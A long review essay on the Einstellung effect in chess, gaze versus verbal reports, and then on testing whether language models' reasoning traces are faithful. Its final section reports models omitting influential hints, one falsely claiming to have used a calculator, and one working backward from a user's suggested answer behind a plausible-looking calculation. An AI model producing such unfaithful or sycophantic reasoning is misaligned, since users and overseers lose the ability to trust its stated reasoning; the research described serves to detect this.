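Sheridan and Reingold used a simpler gaze measure than the one from 2008. They drew a boundary around the corner with the familiar move and recorded how long players looked inside it. Each square was about seven times as wide as the tracker's maximum error, so they could locate fixations reliably. But the corner contained much more than the familiar move, including the pieces defending Black's king.

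### When the familiar move was good

In the first position, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the bishop move. This is surprising, because the experts did much better on the four problems overall. But the groups are too small for the equal numbers to show that skill makes no difference.

The other nine experts chose one of two knight moves that Sheridan and Reingold count as optimal. The researchers divided each attempt into four equal parts and found that these nine experts looked at the corner less and less. The experts and novices who chose the bishop move showed no reliable change. A missing trend in eight people is weak evidence, but the two groups of experts also differed significantly from each other, which is more convincing.

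The chess news site ChessBase (2014) published one example from each group on this position. The expert spent some time looking at the square where the knight belonged, while the amateur looked almost only at the corner.

Because everyone saw the same board, this design makes it easier to compare success with failure. But Sheridan and Reingold sorted the players by the move they chose, and people tend to look at a move they are about to play. Someone who had compared both moves and preferred the bishop move might also have spent the last quarter checking it. So the gaze record fits the familiar move having captured these players' attention, but also an ordinary misjudgment about which move was better.

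### Why count dwells as well as time

The table gives Sheridan and Reingold's gaze measures for the corner, averaged over all four problems.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first fixation in the corner | 407 ms | 719 ms |
| Average length of a dwell | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Number of dwells | 27 | 18 |
| Total time in the corner | 52.0 s | 51.4 s |
| Share of looking time | 62% | 63% |

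Players began each attempt by looking at the centre of the board, so both groups found the corner very quickly. Sheridan and Reingold take this as a sign that everyone started by considering the familiar move. A first glance is weak evidence for that, since a player might look there just because Black's king is under attack. Most players said in the interviews that they had considered the familiar move first, which is better evidence.

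Experts and novices spent almost the same share of their looking time on the corner, although the experts chose much better moves. Sheridan and Reingold argue that this measure isn't always enough because players can have different reasons for looking there. Some may be unable to give up the familiar move, while others may have found the better move and be checking how it affects the pieces in the corner. One expert who preferred the knight move explained that the plan was to bring the knight round to join the attack there. A measure based only on time would count that planning as a failure to give up the familiar move.

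The number of dwells helps to separate these cases. A player who keeps working on the familiar move tends to stay in the corner for long stretches, while a player who is connecting that move with a plan elsewhere looks there briefly many times. The nine successful experts made more dwells in the corner than the players who chose the bishop move, and the gap grew during the attempt. The nine also made more dwells than the other eight experts, so skill alone can't explain the difference.

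The weakness of a count is that it goes up if a player takes longer. This matters little when comparing experts with novices here, because their total times in the corner were so close.

The 2008 curves have the same ambiguity because they show only shares of time. Dwell counts for those players might show whether they examined the smothered mate at length or kept returning to it.

### What the players said afterwards

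At the end of the experiment, Sheridan and Reingold showed players pictures of the four positions with the corner outlined and asked them to recall what they had thought about that corner. Of the eight experts who had chosen the bishop move, two had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. One admitted having been "wrong to think that Ba7 leads to checkmate". Four of the eight novices had not ruled it out either. The remaining players thought the move would improve White's position, and several experts weren't sure it was best.

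The nine successful experts said they had ruled out the mate and then considered a move elsewhere. One recalled looking at the other side of the board because they saw no mate on a7.

These answers describe a different situation from the one in 2008. The earlier players had found a mate that worked and said they were looking for a faster one. In the later experiment, players only had to choose the best move as quickly and accurately as they could. Someone who thought the bishop move gave mate had no reason to look further, and someone who thought it was merely promising may or may not have looked for alternatives. The players also answered afterwards, in response to a picture with the important region already marked, which could easily have shaped what they remembered.

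Sheridan and Reingold describe their result as a replication. That's fair for the gaze of players who choose a familiar, inferior move, but not for the mismatch between gaze and speech, because they recorded no speech during the search.

### When the familiar move was a blunder

In the three positions where the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Both groups gradually looked away from the corner. ChessBase also shows where one expert looked in the position that resembles a smothered mate. The player spent a long time on the familiar idea, then began to look at the best move, rook to b3, and chose it.

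Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have a reason to look for another move once they see that the familiar one is a blunder, but get no such feedback when the familiar move is good. The researchers add that the smothered mate in the 2008 experiment may have reduced players' motivation to keep searching by making the problem seem already solved.

In their magazine article, Bilalić and colleagues say that when the familiar sequence was a mistake, all the experts and most of the novices "detected the alternative". Sheridan and Reingold report only that their players avoided the blunder, which a player can do without finding the best move.

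The comparison also rests on just one position where the familiar move was good, and players always saw it before the three where the familiar move was a blunder. The later positions may have been easier, or players may have become suspicious of mates in the corner after the first one failed. A better test would use one board and move a single piece to turn the familiar move from good to bad.

Even when the familiar solution is bad, people sometimes fail to find a better one, as happened with Luchins's last jug problem and one position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment. So it probably matters whether people notice that the familiar solution is bad, and how hard the alternative is to find.

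### Before the discovery

Sheridan and Reingold's analysis divides each attempt into four parts, which can't show whether a player's gaze shifted before or after the player found the better move. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* (2022) raises this objection and describes an experiment with water jugs that avoids the problem.

Sixty students at Nagoya University solved problems that involved measuring out a target amount with five jugs, A to E. They practised one method, C − D − E, on eight problems that only it could solve. They then had 50 problems that they could solve with either that method or a shortcut, C − A. In one of these, the jugs held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the target was 14, which is both 79 − 24 − 41 and 79 − 65. The jugs stood in a row, so the practised method used those in the middle and on the right, while the shortcut needed one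 on the left.

Participants reported their formula after each problem, so the researchers could examine the problems just before someone first used the shortcut. They compared 21 people who found it with 15 who never did. In the two problems before the discovery, the finders were already looking more at the left-hand jugs, although they were still giving the practised method as their answer. The groups had looked at the jugs in much the same way at the start of training, but the non-finders then concentrated more and more on the jugs they needed, while the finders did not.

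This is better evidence than the chess study provides that a difference in gaze can come before success. But the evidence depends on people reporting the shortcut as soon as they found it, and the researchers excluded four participants who admitted they hadn't. The comparison also leaves out nine people who used the shortcut on the first problem that allowed it, so it provides little evidence about people who were hardly affected by the practice.

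Someone's eyes might also wander to the left because they are bored. Ninomiya, Iwata and colleagues (2023), in *Does the finder of alternatives intentionally seek information*, tested this by hiding the amount each jug held until the participant pointed at it with a mouse. They analysed 90 people recruited online, of whom 27 found the shortcut. In the two problems before finding it, those 27 pointed at the unnecessary jugs more often and for longer than the 63 who never found it. Pointing is deliberate, so boredom is a less likely explanation.

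It's still hard to say how much looking around helped. In the mouse version, people had to uncover jug A to find the shortcut, C − A, so those who kept uncovering that jug had more chances to find it. Since the practised method kept working, ignoring two jugs was a reasonable way to save effort. Unlike the chess experts, none of the participants had claimed to be looking for a shortcut while ignoring the jugs that would have revealed it.

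*Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper about attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder, briefly describes a think-aloud jug study in which participants who were searching for another solution kept starting with the wrong element. If that description is right, the old method influenced what they tried as well as where they looked.

Mario Graf reported a similar gaze pattern at the Austrian Psychological Society's conference in September 2022. In all six eye-tracking experiments covered in his talk, *The mechanism of the Einstellung (set) effect*, he said familiar features immediately drew people's attention. Those who solved the problem then moved their attention away, while those who failed did not. The abstract doesn't describe the tasks or give any numbers, and the experiments don't seem to have been published, so they are weak evidence for now.

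### Anagrams without the gaze pattern

Ellis and Reingold found that familiarity can slow people down without holding their gaze. They gave 60 students 72 anagrams, each with three letters in the middle of the screen and three single letters around them. The answer was a five-letter word made from all three middle letters and two of the others. For the answer TOUCH, the middle letters might be the word HUT or the meaningless string THU.

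People took 15.3 seconds on average to solve an anagram when the middle letters formed a word and 13.4 seconds when they didn't. They solved about half of each kind, with no significant difference. When the middle letters formed a word, people spent less time per dwell on those letters and more per dwell on the single letters. On the chess account, you might instead expect the familiar word to attract their eyes.

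Ellis and Reingold propose that a word is easy to hold in memory, so people can look elsewhere while still thinking about it. They may then have trouble fitting new letters into something they already see as a whole. The familiar word could also lead them to search for related but useless words, which an eye tracker wouldn't detect.

The task differs from the chess problem because the familiar word isn't a solution, so nobody could settle for it. But the result suggests that the smothered mate could keep making other ideas harder to find even after a player has looked away from it.

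In the anagram study, too, what people reported didn't match what their eyes did. After each problem, participants said how they had reached the answer, and for 69% of the anagrams they solved, they said it had come to them suddenly. Yet in the second half of these attempts they were already looking less at the letter that didn't belong, just as they did when they reported working the answer out step by step. An earlier experiment by Ellis and colleagues found that this shift began several seconds before the solution. So people's eyes can reflect progress they aren't aware of making, whereas the chess players' eyes suggested less progress than they thought they were making.

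### Radiologists who look at what they miss

Bilalić and colleagues treat radiologists' failure to notice a second abnormality as closely related to the chess result, but gaze evidence suggests the two errors differ. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, whereas the chess players spent little time looking at the squares they needed.

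Radiologists often look at an abnormality without recognising it, even when there's only one to find. According to *Spatial and time domain analysis of eye-tracking data*, Harold Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists never looked at 30% of the lung cancers they missed. They looked at another 25% without recognising them, and looked at the remaining 45% and decided they weren't cancer.

Adamo and colleagues discuss three explanations for the misses that follow a first discovery:

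- Radiologists feel satisfied and stop early. The evidence is mixed. In one study they spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. Another found shorter searches, but participants ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.
- The first discovery prepares people to see similar things. This is the closest to Bilalić and colleagues' account, and people do miss fewer second targets when the two are alike. But they still miss some when the targets are identical.
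- The first target uses up attention and working memory. In laboratory searches, people miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears once they have found it.

The effect of removing the first target resembles what happens when a chess problem no longer allows the smothered mate. But the cause could be different, since a target can take up memory without directing anyone's eyes. The laboratory results also vary with the task. When people search for the letter T among shapes like the letter L, they never look at about half of the second targets they miss.

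The effect doesn't appear in every image either. *Visual Analysis of Panoramic Radiographs among Pediatric Dental Residents Using Eye-Tracking Technology* tested 30 trainee dentists on two X-rays with abnormalities in several parts of the mouth. 23 trainees showed the effect on one X-ray, but the study didn't find it on the other.

According to the review, radiologists missed fewer second abnormalities on chest X-rays when asked to describe their search aloud, perhaps because talking made them more deliberate. If talking helps chess players in the same way, it can't have caused them to miss the shorter mate. But players who talk would then search somewhat differently from players who stay silent, which makes it harder to compare the 2008 experiment with the one by Sheridan and Reingold.

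### Chess studies since 2023

No chess study published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have repeated the 2008 experiment. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*. Their players wore eye-tracking glasses and looked for checkmates of one to six moves on a real board, with up to 150 seconds for each. The experts made fewer fixations overall than weaker players, but more on the important areas and on the empty squares between pieces. None of the tasks included both a familiar mate and a shorter one, so the study can't show whether the effect occurs on a real board.

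Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, set out to replicate an earlier chess study, but that study was about when experts trust their intuition.

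## Were the players wrong about what they were doing?

The players were wrong about the position. It's harder to say whether they were also wrong about their own thinking, because "I'm looking for a shorter mate" can mean several things, and the gaze data are relevant to only some of them.

### An aim, a process and a result

A player who says this could be asserting any of the following:

- an aim: "I am trying to find a shorter mate"
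- a process: "I am considering other moves"
- a result: "there is no shorter mate"

The players were wrong that there was no better solution, since White could force mate in three moves. But that was a mistake about the position, not about their own minds. A player who said only "I can't find a better solution" would have been right.

The players were probably sincere in trying to find a shorter win. The experimenters had asked for the shortest one, and the players kept going after finding a mate that they could have announced at once. Where they looked can't really show that they weren't trying, because someone who looks for their keys in the wrong room is still trying to find them.

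In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues write that the players said they "looked for a shorter solution". This could mean only that the players wanted a shorter mate, or also that they were going through moves unrelated to the smothered mate. The time they spent looking at the smothered-mate squares gives some reason to doubt that they were going through other moves, but not that they wanted a shorter mate.

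*Inflexibility of experts*, by Bilalić and colleagues, takes these reports at face value and times the searches. Their eye-tracking article contrasts similar reports with where the players were looking. Both articles can be right if the players meant to search but did it poorly. In that case, the few seconds that players typically searched before giving up may include time spent going over the smothered mate again, and the real search would be even shorter.

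The think-aloud method supports some of these statements better than others. The researchers followed a procedure from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued that people can report what is in their mind at that moment but are less reliable when they describe or explain how they think. A player can have a goal in mind, so "I want something shorter" is probably good evidence of an aim, while "I'm considering alternatives" is more of a summary of their thinking. The best evidence of the process would be players naming moves as they tried them.

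Chess players' accounts of their thinking may still have value. Gobet, one of the three researchers behind the eye-tracking experiment, argues in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012) that first-person and experimental data on expertise lead to similar conclusions.

### From looking to thinking

The usual justification for inferring thought from gaze comes from research on reading. In 1980, the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed that a reader's eyes stay on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. This "eye–mind assumption" is plausible for reading because readers mostly take words in order and must look fairly directly at a word to identify it. It's less obviously true of chess, where players can look at the pieces in any order and already know where most of them are.

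In their *Scientific American* article, Bilalić and colleagues make the much stronger claim that eye tracking would "unequivocally tell us" what the players were noticing and ignoring.

Good evidence supports a looser connection between where players look and what they are thinking about. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2014), 17 experts and 24 novices chose the best move in eight positions. Each position came in two versions that differed by one piece, a bishop in one and a knight in the other. The swap changed the best move, so the part of the board that mattered in one version was irrelevant in the other. Both groups spent more time looking at the part that mattered. Experts did so almost immediately, averaging 2.2 fixations on their first visit to the relevant region and 1.4 on their first visit to the irrelevant one.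 Novices averaged about two in each.

So where chess players look depends on what they need to think about. But the analysis covered only attempts in which the player found the best move, so it can't show where people look when they fail. The regions were also large, whereas the 2008 experiment compared individual squares, some of them next to each other. The sample may also not be independent. The experts' average rating and rating range are identical to those in Sheridan and Reingold's 2013 experiment, so they are probably the same 17 people.

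The simple version of the eye–mind assumption fails because people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) asked 40 people whether a king was in check on a board of nine squares. Everyone started by looking at the empty centre square. Experts made the fewest errors and answered 15.9% of the problems without moving their eyes, compared with 2.6% for intermediate players and 1.6% for novices. The experts' average rating was 2117, so they were about as strong as the Candidate Masters in the smothered-mate experiments.

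This task is much easier than finding a mate. The experts answered in less than a second, and nobody would expect a player to keep their eyes still while working out a sequence of moves. But the result shows that strong players can work out how pieces relate to each other without looking at any of them.

Reingold and colleagues also measured how much of a full board players can take in from one fixation. They showed 32 other people a position that alternated with a copy in which one piece had changed, and asked them to find that piece. Grey blobs covered all the pieces outside a circle that moved with the player's gaze. The researchers varied the size of the circle to find how small it could be before it slowed each player down. Experts needed a much larger circle than weaker players when the position came from a real game, which means that they normally use information from further away.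 The difference disappeared when the researchers scrambled the pieces.

Experts often look between pieces, too. Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011), in *It Takes Two*, asked people to tell a rook from a knight, or to say whether a piece was giving check. Novices tended to look straight at the pieces, while experts tended to look beside them or at the centre of the small board. The finding comes from only 11 people, but it fits the other results and makes the word "unequivocally" hard to justify.

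On a full board, experts' gaze is more informative. In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) asked players whether a position contained exactly four knights and bishops. Experts looked at those pieces straight away, while novices also looked at irrelevant ones. So an expert can recognise a piece without looking directly at it, but usually looks near the pieces the task involves.

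Researchers sometimes hide part of a display so that they know exactly what an expert is processing. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, had players search six miniature boards for a double check, and showed the pieces only on the board the player was looking at. Otherwise, experts could have started examining a board before they looked at it. The players in the smothered-mate experiment, by contrast, could see the whole position.

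This is a problem for the 2008 analysis because three of the four squares that Bilalić and colleagues assigned to the shorter mate touch a smothered-mate square: h6 is next to g5, h7 is next to g8, and g7 is next to both f7 and g8. An expert looking at g8 could easily see g7 and h7 as well. Only b2 is far away, and a player who has already noticed the bishop there doesn't need to look again to remember it.

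Players' gaze is even harder to interpret because they have to imagine the position. The two mating sequences first differ at White's second move, but the screen still shows the queen on e2 and the king on g8. To choose that move, a player has to picture the queen on e6 and the king on h8, and it isn't obvious where someone looks when thinking about a piece that has moved only in their head.

The results from the group with the one-solution problem partly answer both objections. These players were also Candidate Masters, so they could presumably take in just as much from one fixation, and they had to find the same queen move in the same imagined position. Yet their gaze settled on the key squares shortly before they announced the mate. If the other group had examined the queen move for long, their gaze would probably have settled on those squares too.

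The players could still have thought of the move and rejected it within a second or so. This would hardly show up in curves that average five players over several seconds, but it would make "I considered other moves" true. Their shock on learning about the shorter mate suggests they hadn't thought of it, but that evidence comes from what they said, not from their gaze.

### Three explanations for the same gaze

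Bilalić and colleagues think the smothered mate captured the players' attention without their knowing it. If so, the players were sincerely trying to look for other solutions but were wrong about what they were actually doing.

People can be unaware of what influences them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. But the chess players were reporting what they were doing at that moment, not explaining a choice. Unconscious capture requires those reports to have been wrong, and Ericsson and Simon would expect people to be better at reporting what they are doing than at reporting causes.

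Familiar chess patterns can also affect players who are trying to ignore them. Reingold and Sheridan describe earlier experiments in which players had to judge whether a marked piece was giving check while ignoring another piece. Experts had trouble when the marked piece wasn't giving check but the other one was. This makes it more plausible that a familiar plan can hold players' attention without their noticing, although influencing a quick judgement is different from steering a deliberate search for several seconds.

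The players may instead have searched properly, but only among variations of the plan they already had. Suppose a player tries to save two moves by giving up the queen on g8 immediately after the first check. If Black's rook takes the queen, the knight mates on f7 on move three. This doesn't work, because the knight on g5 doesn't protect the queen on g8 and Black's king can take it. But the idea is sensible to try, and it depends on g8, f7 and g5, the three squares that Bilalić and colleagues counted as belonging to the smothered mate.

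The example is hypothetical, but it shows how someone could really be considering a different move while their eyes stayed on the familiar squares. The player would be right that they were searching, but the moves they considered would be too similar to the one they already had. In the think-aloud jug study, people who wanted another solution kept starting with the wrong element, which seems to be this kind of search.

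If chess players did the same, you would expect them to mention some of the failed variations. A series of failed attempts with the same pieces would have been a clue to why they missed the faster mate, but the verbal reports didn't reveal the reason. That counts slightly against this explanation, though strong players can try and reject a move faster than they can say it.

A third possibility, close to one Sheridan and Reingold raised in 2013, is that the players checked briefly and stopped because the problem seemed solved. In that case, their eyes stayed on the smothered-mate squares because the players were mostly making sure the mate worked.

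The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Was "I am considering other moves" true? | Effect of searching for longer | What players would say during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured attention | Mostly not | Little, as long as the smothered mate works | That they are searching, but with few other moves named |
| Variations of the known plan | Yes, but the moves were too similar | Some, once they run out of variations | Failed versions of the same attack |
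| Brief check | For a few seconds at most | Large | One or two moves, or the smothered mate again, followed by an answer |

Players in the one-solution group found the shorter mate once the smothered mate was gone. All three explanations predict this, so the result doesn't favour captured attention over the other two. Moving the bishop removed the distraction, but it also left players without a plan to vary and without a mate to settle for, so they would naturally keep looking.

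The short search times are most consistent with a brief check. Bilalić and colleagues reject a motivational explanation because the players who succeeded hadn't searched for longer, but stronger players may recall the queen move sooner.

The magazine article gives a time of 37 seconds for the eye-tracked players. If that figure is right, it covers the whole attempt, including finding the smothered mate and checking its five moves, so the players may have had only a few seconds left to look for anything else.

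Other evidence is harder to reconcile with a brief check. In the newspaper anecdote, strong players still denied that a faster mate existed after hearing that it did. They could hardly have thought the problem was solved, though the article doesn't say how long they looked the second time. Players who had seen the other board were also slower on the one-solution problem. If stopping early were the whole explanation, the smothered mate should have caused them little trouble once it no longer worked. Captured attention explains the delay more naturally, and so does a habit of trying variations of the old plan first.

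Stopping early may explain part of the failure, but it doesn't explain why players spent the few seconds they had looking mostly around the smothered mate. Captured attention could explain this, but so could a search among variations, and the published gaze curves fit both. Dwell counts would help only a little, because a player could return to the same squares many times to test variations or because they couldn't stop thinking about the first idea. The difference matters for whether the players were wrong about their own thinking, because a player who was testing variations really was considering other moves.

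### Would more thought have helped?

Experts usually choose better moves when they think for longer. *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the first move players proposed in each position with the one they chose after up to five minutes of thought. Stronger players proposed better first moves, but in complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first choice.

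The measured improvement may understate how much thinking helps, because players had already spent some time getting to know the position before they proposed anything. Their first proposals were therefore not pure intuition.

Time seems to matter particularly for tactics, which are short forcing sequences like the two mates. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) describes an experiment in which players chose a move quickly, listed other candidates, and then picked the best. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in positions that called for long-term planning, especially under time pressure. Many of the players given the smothered mate answered almost as if they were under time pressure, though they weren't.

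Another minute might not have been enough to find the shorter mate. Players can improve on a first move by discovering what's wrong with it, as Sheridan and Reingold's players probably did when the familiar move was a blunder. Nothing was wrong with the smothered mate, so examining it more carefully would only have confirmed that it worked. Extra time would have helped only if the players had used some of it to look for a different idea. An average gain over many positions doesn't show how often players do that when they already have a winning move.

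## How can one test whether a reasoning trace drives a model's answer?

Researchers have four main ways to check a model's reasoning trace against other evidence, as eye tracking does for chess players' commentary. They can plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it, cut or corrupt the trace and see whether the answer changes, identify the internal features that produce an answer, or read from the model's activations what it is likely to output.

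Models are much easier to test than chess players. A researcher can rerun a model on the same problem with one sentence or one internal value changed, and unlike a player, the model carries nothing over from the first attempt.

Whether an answer depends on the trace is a separate question from whether the trace mentions what determined the answer. Suppose a user suggests an answer and the model writes a plausible argument for it. The answer may well depend on the steps of that argument. But if the suggestion determined those steps and the trace never mentions it, the trace is still unfaithful.

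### Why attention weights aren't the model's gaze

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's attention weights are numbers that set how much information it copies from each token, so a large weight on a word can seem equivalent to a person looking at that word.

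Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that, in small text-processing networks, they could often substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that nobody had trained a model that would produce those substitute weights, and that a prediction can have more than one reasonable explanation. So attention weights can be informative, but you can't assume that a heavily weighted word affected the answer.

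Another problem is that an attention weight shows where information came from but not what it was. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, finishes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model's representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and they influenced how it wrote that line. An attention head that drew on the line break could therefore pick up a planned rhyme, but its attention weights would show only that it had attended to the line break.

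A person's eyes also rest on one place at a time, while a transformer has many attention heads working at once. The comparison between gaze and attention may be better for some models that process images. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions earlier work in which a small set of heads controlled both a model's "gaze" and what it reported looking at.

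### Planting a hint

In a typical hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert chose option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises an early version of this test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Turpin's team prompted models with worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers fitted the bias, but their traces gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples.

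*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a much larger test of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. These models write thinking text and then a separate answer for the user. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model, only the thinking text acknowledged the hint 55.4% of the time, only the answer did 0.5% of the time, and neither did 11.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, about 32%, both presumably did.

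The thinking text acknowledged the hint in roughly 88% of cases, but the answer, which is the part users would normally read, did so in only about a third. The traces were therefore fairly informative, at least about planted hints. The results varied widely, though, and for some combinations of model and hint type, the thinking text acknowledged the hint and the answer left it out more than 90% of the time.

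When a hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace omits something that affected the answer. But the trace may still have driven the answer, because the hint could have changed which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments could have led to the answer. Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so researchers need to know how often the answer would have changed without a hint.

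A trace that mentions the hint isn't necessarily faithful either. It might contain a dismissal of the hint, followed by an argument for the hinted answer that played no part in the model's choice. Even if a model's traces reliably mention a conspicuous hint, they may still leave out less obvious influences.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful traces without planting anything. One kind it finds is the illogical shortcut, where a trace makes an invalid step and continues as if it were valid. The researchers tested whether models could recognise these errors by having them grade their own traces in a separate chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, flagged all 13 of its traces in which a person had confirmed such an error. The researchers take results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical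 errors.

I'd be cautious about that conclusion, 

because the same model also flagged 40 of its other 56 questions. Spotting an error when asked to grade a finished trace also doesn't show that the model registered it while writing.

### Cutting the trace short or corrupting it

One can test more directly whether an answer depends on a trace by changing the trace. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then cut each trace off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, it didn't need the rest of the trace to reach that answer.

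In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there and answered again. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what percentage of the population own at least four. The original trace correctly reaches 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. So in this case the answer did depend on the written numbers.

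The table gives a score for each test. The score is higher when altering the trace changed the answer more often, and zero would mean it never did.

| Questions | Cutting the trace | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
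| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions, most of which the model could already answer without it. On the algebra problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

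An answer can depend on a trace without becoming more accurate. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so the trace must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. On the text-completion questions, accuracy fell.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways a trace might help even if the model doesn't use the reasoning it states. To check whether the extra text just lets the model do more computation, they replaced the trace with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy. They also paraphrased the trace, in case its exact wording carried information that human readers can't see, but this made little difference.

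Larger models often relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The researchers found the same pattern with addition problems, and models of a given size relied on the trace more when the sums were harder. This suggests that a model's reliance on a trace depends heavily on whether it can solve the problem without one. The percentages may be a poor guide to current reasoning models, which write much longer traces and tackle much harder problems.

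*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applies similar tests to models that split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary trace did, so the way a model writes out its reasoning also affects how much its answer depends on that reasoning.

Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less confident but keeps the same answer. *LIFT* (2025) uses a more sensitive measure, which compares the probability of the answer with and without the end of the trace. For step *i* of a trace with *n* steps, the score is

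log p(answer | question, steps 1 to n) − log p(answer | question, steps 1 to i − 1).

If the full trace gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the first two steps alone give it 0.45, the score for step 3 is log 2, or about 0.69. A score near zero means the earlier steps alone make the answer about as likely as the full trace does.

If removing part of a trace doesn't change the answer, that part wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it in the original run. Similarly, if you cover the last lines of someone's written calculation and they still give the right total, they may have finished it in their head, although they would otherwise have used the paper.

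A changed answer can also have more than one explanation. The last sentences of a trace usually state the answer, and the model may be copying it from there. Cutting those sentences would then change the answer even if the argument before them had no effect on it. In the mistake test, an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have either ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it.

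*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines corrupted reasoning steps with measurements of the model's internal states, on bracket-matching, logical deduction and arithmetic tasks. But it includes only problems that the model answered correctly, so it can't show what happens when reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning process. They could see whether changing the reasoning trace changed the answer, but not what happened in between.

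### Tracing the features behind an answer

Lindsey and colleagues tried to observe those intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual units in a model's network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers worked with features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. Train a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activity with 30 million features.
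2. Run it on a prompt and map which active features influence one another and the output.
3. Remove the connections that contribute little and group similar features together.
4. Suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, even though it hadn't written it down.

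The researchers then studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum must end in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

That incorrect description wasn't a reasoning trace, because the model wrote it only when asked, after it had already answered in one word. It's closer to a chess player's recollection after a game than to a think-aloud report, so it doesn't show that the model would misdescribe its method while working through a sum.

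Lindsey and colleagues compare three cases that do involve reasoning traces. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the features showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its trace implied. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

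In the third case, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The features showed that the model worked backwards from the user's answer. It divided 4 by 5, wrote 0.8 as the cosine, and then multiplied by 5 to reach 4. Suppressing the division features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the trace consistently ended at the new number. When they did the same with the square root problem, the model still got the right answer.

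A hint test would show that the user's suggestion affected the answer, but not how. The tracing shows that the suggestion affected an intermediate step that looks like a real calculation. The model used the 0.8 it had written, so the trace did affect the answer. But the trace was unfaithful, because the model got the 0.8 by working backward from the answer that number was supposed to support.

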